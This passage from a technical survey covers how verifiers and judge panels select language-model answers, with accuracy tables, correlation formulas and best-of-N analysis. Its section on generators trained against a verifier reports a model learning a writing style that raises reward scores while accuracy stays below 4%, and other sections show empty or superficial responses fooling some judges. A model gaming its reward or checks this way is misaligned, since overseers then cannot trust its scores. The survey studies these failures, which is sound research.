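| Top reward model on a leaderboard | 78.2% | 49.7% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of the top ten | 75.4% | 41.3% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver's average is slightly above the 86.7% that o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored with one attempt per question.

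Running 33 verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from the question and the candidate. On GPQA Diamond, the small model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy, and they report that it cut verification compute by 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, so it's unclear how well it would work on a different kind of question.

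Weaver's results depend heavily on the preparation in steps 2 and 3. Leaving every threshold at 0.5 lowered its GPQA Diamond accuracy to 52.0%, and keeping all the verifiers had the same effect. Iyengar's results also raise some doubt about the selected answers. Iyengar picked candidates using the scores in Weaver's public release and got only about 43% on GPQA, worse than asking a single judge, although the same scores worked well on MATH-500.

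### Doing without labels

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses no labelled questions. For each question, it chooses thresholds that make the verifiers' verdicts look as independent as possible. It can test this without an answer key by comparing agreement among three verifiers to agreement between two. If errors are independent, the ratio of three-way to two-way excess agreement depends only on which verifier is the third, so FUSE looks for thresholds that keep the ratio for each third verifier steady across all pairs of the others.

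FUSE then estimates each verifier's accuracy and p from the agreement rates. It uses these estimates to calculate how likely each candidate is to be right, given the verdicts of any three verifiers, and averages the results over all sets of three. The averaged probabilities serve as stand-in labels for training a simple weighted combination of the original scores. Because FUSE works with three verifiers at a time, it doesn't have to assume that the errors of all the verifiers are jointly independent.

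Lee and colleagues tested FUSE on Weaver's data and on two newer question sets: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions in many subjects) and problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist. Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions.

| Questions and generator | One attempt | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Llama 70B | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
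| GPQA Diamond, Llama 8B | 28.3% | 38.4% | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
| IMO Shortlist, Qwen3-30B | 53.3% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

The plain average here is a much stronger baseline than the average of ten reward models in the original Weaver results. For Llama 70B, where the majority vote scored 49.5%, averaging the verifiers' scores gained 8.1 points over the vote, and FUSE's weights added another 6.8. (The two papers seem to use the name GPQA Diamond for different sets of questions. On the set whose voting and coverage figures match the original ones, Weaver scored 66.4% in the rerun instead of 72.1%, and the plain average scored 60.1%.)

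Weighting the verifiers didn't improve results on the IMO problems, where the nine verifiers were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent. On Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers kept only questions with at least one right candidate, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%. With seven verifiers, including GPT-5.2, FUSE gained 2.2 points over choosing at random, out of a possible 47.9. The verifiers apparently didn't help much with questions this hard.

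Weights also have to suit the questions. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from five benchmarks but gave Weaver labels from only one of them. With Llama 8B as the generator, Weaver scored 58.4%, below the plain average's 64.2%. FUSE, which estimates accuracy separately for each question, scored 65.2%.

### One model with several prompts

A single model can act as a panel if it can check for different kinds of error. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, using olympiad proofs written by language models and graded by people. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%.

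The main weakness of small open models was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models. In one example, gpt-oss-120b repeated a proof's invalid step and approved the proof. In another, it identified a missing argument, supplied one itself, and approved the proof.

The researchers had Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, write prompts to prevent such failures. Because the model tends to fix proofs, one prompt asks it to repair the proof and to reject the original if it needed repair. Across 12 prompts from Claude Code, gpt-oss-120b found 137 of 140 known errors, while with the strictest single prompt it found only 108. But rejecting a proof whenever any prompt finds a fault would rule out far too many correct ones, since individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

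A second search therefore looked for prompts and a voting rule that would also accept correct proofs. The final version makes 12 calls, running a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve. On the ProofBench set, this method raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of proofs that received the same verdict in all three repeated runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

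Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have most of the mathematical ability needed to check these proofs, but that general prompts don't reliably bring it out. The specialised prompts seem to transfer to other models, since the search for them used only gpt-oss-120b but all four small models improved. But the comparison gives the small model 12 specialised calls and the frontier models one general prompt, so it doesn't show how the frontier models would do with the same help.

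### Nine judges that count as two

A panel of strong models from different companies can still add almost nothing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. This task differs from checking solutions because some of the sentences are ambiguous, so an answer counted as wrong may be a reasonable minority reading.

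The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, while its best member, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8% alone. If the judges had made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates but independently, the vote would have scored about 94%.

The effective number of votes measures how much of a panel is redundant. Record each judge's error on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose that each judge's errors have variance v and that any two judges' errors have correlation rho. The average error of k judges then has variance

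v × (1 + (k − 1) × rho) / k

The average of n independent judges would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives the formula used earlier for Fermi estimates, with n as the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × rho)

The average correlation among the nine judges was 0.391, so the panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. With the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

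Shared errors also make unanimous answers less reliable. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If they had erred independently, fewer than one in a thousand unanimous answers would have been wrong. Unanimous answers were still more accurate than the panel's answers on the other items, of which only 63.1% were right.

Kohli found similar redundancy on two other inference datasets and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses. On RewardBench, nine judges were worth 1.99 votes, and the panel scored 92.7% while its best member scored 95.5%. Asking the judges to reason before answering made the MNLI panel slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.456 and lowering accuracy to 69.2%.

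Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. Judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60. Models gained more from checking other families' answers than their own in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, but using judges from different companies doesn't ensure that a panel's verdicts are independent.

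### When asking again lowers precision

Adding verifiers can make selection worse. Suppose a pool has 50 right and 50 wrong candidates, and a judge always accepts 45 of the right ones and always rejects the other five. Ten of the wrong candidates contain obvious mistakes that the judge always catches. The other 40 wrong candidates look plausible, and the judge accepts each of them on 70% of calls. The table shows what happens if the system calls the judge several times per candidate and accepts the candidates that the judge accepted on most calls.

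| Calls per candidate | Right accepted | Wrong accepted (expected) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 28.0 | 61.6% |
| 3 | 45 | 31.4 | 58.9% |
| 9 | 45 | 36.0 | 55.5% |
| Unlimited | 45 | 40.0 | 52.9% |

A single call catches 30% of the plausible mistakes by chance. A majority vote over repeated calls catches fewer of them, because it amplifies the verdict the judge gives more often. If the judge instead accepted each of the 50 wrong candidates on 40% of calls, a majority vote over three calls would reduce the wrong acceptances from 20 to 17.6 and raise precision from 69% to 72%.

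Iyengar gives the exact condition. A majority of k calls has lower precision than one call when

FPR with k calls / FPR with one call > TPR with k calls / TPR with one call

Voting hurts when it multiplies the false positive rate by more than it multiplies the true positive rate. This condition applies when the generator can keep producing candidates until some are accepted. With only a few candidates, extra calls also change how often the system accepts nothing.

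Iyengar tested this with eight of Weaver's judges, sending each call to one of them at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied wrong acceptances by 1.052 and right ones by 1.026, so the condition held. As in the example, this happened because at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. The share of problems solved changed only slightly, by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine calls multiplied wrong acceptances by 0.75 and right ones by 1.07, and with 64 candidates they raised accuracy by 4.8 points. A few dozen labelled candidates per question, with several verdicts on each, were enough to tell which case applied.

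### Requiring every verifier to accept

Some systems return a candidate only if several verifiers in a row accept it, which seems safer than a majority vote. Suppose half of all candidates are right, and each of five verifiers accepts every right candidate and 30% of the wrong ones. If the verifiers err independently, a wrong candidate passes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so 99.8% of the candidates that pass are right.

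Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, recalculates this for checks that tend to miss the same errors. If two verdicts on the same wrong candidate have a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% of the candidates that pass five checks are right, and errors are about 20 times as common as the independent calculation predicts. The first check works as well as it does in the independent calculation, but the wrong candidates that reach later checks are mostly ones that this kind of verifier tends to accept.

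If some mistakes fool every check, there is also a limit that more checks can't raise. With b as the share of wrong candidates that always pass,

highest possible precision = p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With p at 0.5 and b at 0.1, this is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%.

Long chains can also do harm by rejecting right candidates. In one of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of right candidates and 30% of wrong ones on average. Precision peaks at 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after 20. Few right candidates reliably pass every check, while some wrong ones almost always do, so wrong ones eventually make up a growing share of the survivors. All these figures come from theory and simulated data, and nobody has measured the correlations for a real chain of this kind. Han suggests getting a first estimate by running a verifier at least twice on wrong answers from the actual generator.

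### Better weights or different evidence

Weighting helps when verifiers differ a lot in quality and their errors are not too alike. Weaver's verifiers fit this description. The best of the larger ones was about 29 points more accurate than the worst, and the average correlation between their scores was only about 0.03. Kohli's judges were much more uniform, with error rates between 28% and 36%, so there was little for weights to correct. Weighting them by accuracy, measured with the answer key, raised the MNLI panel from 72.0% to 72.2%. (Correlations between scores and between errors aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large.)

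Estimating weights from agreement is riskier when verifiers share mistakes, because the method can't distinguish shared mistakes from shared accuracy. In the earlier example with verifiers A, B and C, suppose B and C share a blind spot, so they both accept 40% of candidates instead of 31%. The same calculation gives d_A = 0.51, d_B = 0.95 and d_C = 0.63, so A, the most accurate verifier, appears to be the worst. Kohli tried an older method that also estimates accuracy from agreement, and it lowered the MNLI panel's score to 70.7%.

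When verifiers make the same mistakes, the system needs a check that fails for different reasons. Another model may provide this, but running the code or looking up a fact is probably safer, since the result doesn't depend on how convincing a candidate looks to a language model. In the example with repeated calls, 45 right and 40 wrong candidates remained however often the system called the judge. Suppose a set of tests passes 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones, however plausible they look. Running the tests once on those 85 candidates would leave about 40 right and 8 wrong, raising precision from 53% to 84%.

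## What mistakes do learned verifiers make?

Besides favouring certain positions and model families, learned verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, in proportions that vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic verifiers, mostly verifiers used to train models. It cites a result from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues), in which one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model from Nvidia, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

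### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

A verifier's accuracy mixes its two error rates in a proportion that depends on how many candidates are right. Applying the rates above to pools of different quality gives:

| Right candidates in the pool | Accuracy, language-model verifier | Accuracy, AceMath | Precision, language-model verifier | Precision, AceMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.9% | 90.6% | 38.4% | 88.4% |
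| 50% | 75.1% | 79.4% | 71.4% | 96.8% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 68.2% | 90.9% | 99.2% |

AceMath is more accurate than the language-model verifier when most candidates are wrong but less accurate when most are right, although its error rates are the same in every row. Its precision is always higher, but it misses right candidates. If a pool contains only one right candidate, AceMath rejects it 39% of the time. When half the candidates are right, a system that keeps drawing until the verifier accepts one would need an average of 3.2 draws with AceMath and 1.7 with the language-model verifier.

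The likelihood ratios differ even more, at about 30 for AceMath and 2.5 for the language model. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, a verdict needed a ratio of about 32 to overturn a three-to-one vote on GSM8K. AceMath's verdicts would come close to that threshold, while the language model's could do little more than break ties.

AceMath's 2.0% may understate how often it errs. El Mansouri and colleagues measured it on 1,494 GSM8K examples, half of them wrong answers made by changing numbers in correct ones. An altered number is probably easier to spot than a mistake a model makes itself. But planted errors aren't always easy to catch. By the same method, another mathematics reward model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of right ones, and a reward model for programs accepted 53% of those with inserted bugs.

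The 39.2% also depends on a threshold, because AceMath outputs a score and the researchers had to choose how high it must be for an answer to count as accepted. A lower threshold would reject fewer right answers and accept more wrong ones. Best-of-N selection doesn't use a threshold, so a reward model that gives every answer a low score can still rank the right one first.

Verifiers sometimes reject right answers because they can't solve the problem themselves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models as verifiers without reference answers. The verifiers often solved the problem and compared answers, so when their own solution was wrong they rejected a right candidate. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers in the same study rejected 0.6% of right answers on the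 easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. This is bad for selection because right answers to hard problems tend to be in the minority, so a vote on those problems is most likely to need correcting.

### Does a verifier check logic or style?

A process reward model should give a solution the same score if someone rewords it and a much lower score if someone breaks its logic. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of change to thousands of solutions and recorded how two open models' scores changed on a scale from 0 to 1.

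| Change to the solution | Should the score fall? | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording or padding | No | Almost always moved less than 0.1 | Almost always moved less than 0.1 |
| Pairing it with an unrelated question | Yes | Typically fell by about 0.8 | Mostly stayed high |
| Inserting a false assumption | Yes | Fell by varying amounts, less overall | Fell by 1 for some, barely moved for many |

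These tests show that each model has a large blind spot, and that a high score from either is weak evidence of valid logic. They don't establish the broader conclusion of Tiwari and colleagues that such models mainly detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning. Both models ignored rewording, as a good verifier should, and each caught one kind of corruption fairly well, which a pure fluency detector wouldn't have done.

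Qwen's failure to catch good solutions to a different question may come from its training. Its developers trained it to find the first wrong step, and such a solution might not contain one. In selection, the nearest equivalent is a candidate that misreads the question and then reasons correctly, so a system using this verifier needs another way to catch misreadings. Adding the Skywork model might help, since the two models fail on different things.

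Software can reliably check the equations in a solution, which avoids the problem of style, but this check misses most faults. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that tests whether a solution's equations are true, without an answer key or judge model. Of the solutions that failed, 67.1% contained no false equation. The detector scored 0.741 at separating failed solutions from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It flagged solutions that followed the wrong plan less often than correct solutions, so a person or another system still has to judge whether the calculations suit the problem.

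Empty or superficial responses can also win approval from some language-model judges.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Cobbe and colleagues labeled solutions using only their final answers. A verifier trained on such labels learns to accept right answers reached by faulty reasoning, which matters more when such answers are common.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers and mark those with serious faults. The annotators looked for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore minor slips. The "false positives" in the title are correct answers with faulty reasoning, not wrong answers that a verifier accepts. The solutions came from general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and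 covered 90 AIME problems and samples of 100 problems each from MATH and the harder Omni-MATH.

Faulty solutions turned up for every model and every dataset. Generating more candidates and picking the best with a 72-billion-parameter reward model didn't remove them. They were more common on harder problems, which may be why Brown and colleagues found few of them on grade-school problems.

On AIME, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a smaller share of faulty solutions than Llama 3.1 70B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Llama's logical errors and its tendency to skip steps. A skipped step isn't necessarily wrong, so part of the difference may come from how much each model writes down.

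The audit also lowers the estimate of how much a better selector could gain. Annotators found faulty reasoning more often among the correct answers that count towards coverage than among the correct answers the reward model picked. When Wang and colleagues counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the gap between coverage and best-of-N shrank. Part of this gap therefore consists of correct answers that a verifier could reasonably reject after reading the reasoning.

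Wang and colleagues didn't test models that reason at length before answering, but newer models have the same problem. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. About one in six of the solutions with right answers (24 of 154) contained a false step. The study defined errors more narrowly than the mathematics audit in one way, since an omitted step counted only if something false followed from it.

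The count of 24 is uncertain. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, and two language models labelled all of them through a debate. The two sets agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases. If experts find it this hard to agree, a verifier probably can't learn the distinction from cheap labels. In Wang and colleagues' tests, neither GPT-4o nor two large open models could reliably find the faulty solutions.

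### New subjects and new formats

A verifier that works in one subject can fail in another. In the experiments by Liu and by Lightman and colleagues, verifiers that beat a vote on competition mathematics did worse than a vote on science questions.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences with about 4,000 questions in four subjects. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered each question, and experts labelled the answers. The verifiers also saw a reference answer, so they only had to decide whether the two answers matched, which should be much easier than judging an answer without a reference. The table shows results for xVerify-8B-I, a model trained to make this comparison.

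| Subject | Accuracy | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.6% | 55.8% |
| Chemistry | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Biology | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| Physics | 92.7% | 92.7% |

In mathematics, the verifier rejected 44% of the right answers and still had an accuracy of almost 82%. Those two figures can both be true only if at most 42% of the answers were right, so that rejecting most things was usually correct. All four xVerify models accepted only 54% to 65% of right answers in mathematics, perhaps because people and models can write one formula in so many equivalent ways. (The figures for the smallest and largest models seem to swap places between two of the experiments, but the range is the same either way.)

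A verifier can fail to return a valid verdict at all. When researchers limited verdicts to eight tokens (word fragments), every Qwen3 model failed this way, presumably because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. A selector that treats a missing verdict as a rejection would discard good candidates without any evidence against them. Zhou and colleagues instead count a missing verdict as half an acceptance.

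### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to see

Upgrading the generator can greatly change a verifier's error rates, even if the verifier stays the same. Zhou and colleagues had each of their 15 models judge solutions by all the others. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. They compared generators only on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the difference isn't simply due to Qwen3 failing on harder problems.

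Weak generators tend to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Strong generators are more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors, and it found fewer as generators got stronger. The trend also held for verifiers that reason at length and for one with 235 billion parameters.

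Errors in the answer keys may explain part of the fall from 68% to 17%, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. A strong generator makes few real errors, so a larger share of its "wrong" answers could be right answers that the key marks wrong, and a verifier is correct to accept those. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

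The effect on selection is large. Suppose half of all candidates are right and the verifier accepts 95% of the right ones from either generator. When Llama generates the candidates, 75% of those accepted are right, a gain of 25 points over picking at random, compared with 53% and a gain of 3 points when Qwen3 generates them.

Zhou and colleagues measured the gain by comparing the average accuracy of accepted candidates with that of all candidates. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, using GPT-4o as the verifier cut Gemma 2 9B's deficit against Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. On complete datasets, verification mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator. For the strongest generators, the gain was at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o was little better as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B.

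These results also support the idea that weaker generators explain part of the large gains that Lu and colleagues saw when models checked other families' answers.

### Do the proposed fixes work?

A verifier trained on a fixed set of errors may not recognise new ones. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) therefore train a verifier against an opponent. The opponent, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, tries to change a correct reasoning step into a wrong one that the verifier will accept. It earns 1 point if the verifier accepts the wrong step, 0 if the verifier rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier, another copy of the same model, earns 1 point for each correct verdict and loses 1 for each incorrect one. As the opponent improves, the verifier is trained on subtler errors.

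Juneja and colleagues had a verifier choose among up to five versions of each step while a solver worked. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier process reward model, but the individual scores for the four solvers in their main comparison suggest a slightly smaller gain, of 1.8 to 2.9 points over the best trained alternative. Scores did not improve on MATH-500, which resembles the training data, but rose by 3.7 to 6.4 points on OlympiadBench. This suggests that adversarial training mainly helps the verifier on problems unlike its training data. An automatic rule, not a person, decided whether an altered step was wrong, so the verifier may have learned some false labels.

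Yeadon and colleagues found that giving a verifier a reference answer mostly helps it judge the answer, not the reasoning. They asked eight models to find errors in the physics solutions. A trusted reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. The share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. There was no sign of improvement on faulty solutions with right answers, where the share flagged changed by −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0).

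They then gave seven of the models false references. When the reference matched a solution's wrong answer, the models flagged the solution 65.9 points less often than with the true reference, and 38.9 points less often than with no reference. When a false reference contradicted a sound solution, they flagged it 58.0 points more often. In 82.9% of those new flags, the model blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. The models apparently inferred from the answer that the solution contained an error, then chose a step to blame.

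A program can compare answers without being swayed like this, but it makes the opposite mistake of rejecting right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that over 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected about 14% of right answers in mathematics. One checker rejected more than half of the right answers to a set of general science questions. Cai and colleagues give the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3. A selector in use has no reference answer, so references are more useful for testing a verifier beforehand.

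Another option is a discriminative verifier, which outputs a verdict or score directly, whereas a generative one writes out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds on superficial responses, which fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases. Discriminative verifiers were much more robust. This is good evidence that they resist superficial responses, but not that they follow an argument better. Both process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested output scores directly, and both missed many broken solutions.

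The remaining option is to measure the error rates again whenever the generator changes. Zhou and colleagues' results are strong evidence that old rates can't be trusted, and 100 wrong candidates from the new generator are enough to detect a large change. With that many, a measured rejection rate of 68% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a fall to 17% would be clear. Strong generators require more labeling, because someone has to label about 2,000 candidates to find 100 wrong ones if the generator is right 95% of the time. If the new rates show that the verifier has stopped catching errors, the system still needs a better verifier.

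### When a generator trains against the verifier

All the results so far concern verifiers scoring answers from generators that weren't trained to raise those scores. Developers also use verifiers to provide rewards in training, and a generator can then learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. Picking the top-scoring answer from a large pool also favors such answers, but less strongly and without changing the generator.

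Tiwari and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems with a process reward model's score as its only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Rephrasing the solutions removed about 43% of the increase in reward, so the model had learned a style that raised the verifier's scores. This is better evidence that style can inflate scores than the rewording tests, where scores barely moved, but the model needed training to find a style that worked.

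Huang and colleagues found that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set didn't predict whether a generator trained with it would learn to exploit its mistakes. They fine-tuned a small generative verifier, which made it more accurate on their test set. A generator trained with the fine-tuned verifier reached an average of 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks before it began exploiting the verifier's mistakes. With the original, less accurate verifier, the generator reached 57.3% and showed no sign of exploiting it. A generator trained with a discriminative verifier also showed no sign of exploitation.

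Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage in training depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can find an error and exploit it repeatedly. In one study they cite, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Training can average out such errors over many questions, but a selector chooses an answer to each question separately. If its verifier reversed its verdicts on 40% of questions, the selector would prefer wrong candidates on all of those questions.

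## Can drawing more candidates make the selected answer worse?

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, drawing another candidate can only help. Real verifiers accept some wrong answers, so the effect of a larger pool depends on the selection rule. As the pool grows, accuracy rises up to a limit if the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, but it may rise and then fall if the system returns the top-scoring candidate.

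### Picking at random among accepted candidates

Suppose that a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system returns one of the accepted candidates at random, or nothing if there are none. For a single candidate, let a be the chance that it is right and the verifier accepts it, and s the chance that the verifier accepts it at all:

a = TPR × p

s = a + FPR × (1 − p)

The verifier accepts at least one of N independent candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is right with probability a/s, however many others the verifier has accepted. This is the precision in Lu and colleagues' formula. Multiplying the two gives the success formula that Iyengar proves:

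P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The table applies it to a generator that is right 30% of the time and a verifier with a TPR of 0.9.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success, FPR of 0.2 | Success, FPR of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% | 69% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 78% |
| 100 | 100% | 66% | 79% |

With an FPR of 0.2, a is 0.27 and s is 0.41, so success can't exceed 0.27/0.41, or 66%. Ten candidates are enough to reach that ceiling, and a thousand wouldn't do better, because new draws add right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. Halving the FPR raises the ceiling to 79%. Raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 would raise it only to 68%, since rejecting a right candidate does little harm when more will be drawn.

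Wrong acceptances do much less harm when the pool is small. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most N × FPR, where N is the number of candidates, compared with a verifier that has the same TPR but rejects every wrong candidate. With five candidates and an FPR of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that without a sound verifier, a system's accuracy depends on whether the model's most common answer is right. That seems too pessimistic. If most of the wrong candidates in the example share one answer, a vote over a large pool will always be wrong, but the system can still reach 66% accuracy with the imperfect verifier.

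Picking at random among accepted candidates gives the same success rate as taking the first one accepted, so the system can stop drawing candidates once the verifier accepts one. Iyengar simulated this on programming-contest problems, using the public test cases as the verifier. Stopping early gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on problems that were still unsolved raised the success rate by 0.56 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.80).

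### When a wrong answer is worse than none

The success formula counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. If wrong answers do more harm, drawing more candidates can make the system worse even while its accuracy rises.

Suppose half of all problems are easy, with p = 0.6, and half are hard, with p = 0.01. The verifier accepts every right candidate and 10% of wrong ones. In the last column, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one.

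| Candidates | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Points per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 24 |
| 3 | 46% | 16% | 30 |
| 10 | 50% | 34% | 16 |
| 30 | 51% | 47% | 4 |

The system solves most of the easy problems within three attempts. Later attempts are mostly on hard problems, where nearly every answer the verifier accepts is wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer were four points, one attempt would be best, and if it were eight, the system would do better not to try.

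Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real code. Their verifier was the set of tests that comes with HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks, and they used a much longer set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

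When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. The calculation treated computation as free, so the limit came entirely from wrong answers. The penalties were hypothetical, and Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate how much harm a wrong program does in practice. For some models, including Code Llama, wrong answers built up much more slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

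Programs that passed the tests were also more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Several weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy was higher than the share of their accepted programs that were correct. Much of the difference came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests might let some of these models catch up.

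Later work by Iyengar supports part of this. Iyengar's formula shows that the ceiling applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, not just to unit tests. Iyengar also reports replicating a link between a model's accuracy and its false positives, but the two papers measure different rates. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rises as models get stronger, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

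A strong model's errors can be harder to catch, yet a smaller share of its accepted programs can be wrong because it makes far fewer errors. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time, and the tests accept all of its right programs and 1.5% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 100 right ones and about 14 wrong ones pass, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. Now suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept all of its right programs and 31% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 900 right ones and 31 wrong ones pass, so 3% of the accepted programs are wrong.

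Reward models may accept more of a stronger model's wrong answers mostly because of where the score threshold for acceptance is set. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B and from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did, about what chance would produce. This adjustment isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests, which have no threshold.

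### Why the highest score can mislead

Best-of-N selection depends on how reliable the verifier is on the answers it scores highest. With 64 candidates, the selected answer is in the top 1% of the generator's possible answers, ranked by the verifier's score, about half the time. A verifier that is unreliable only on that top 1% can still look accurate on average.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with a formula that makes this exact. Let u be a candidate's score rank among everything the generator might write, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the chance that a candidate at that rank is right. The winner ranks below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N, so

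accuracy with N candidates = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Suppose that 10% of candidates in the lower half of the scores are right, and 60% of those in the upper half, except that in the top 1% only 10% are right. The formula gives:

| Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% |
| 8 | 55.9% |
| 64 | 36.3% |
| 256 | 13.8% |

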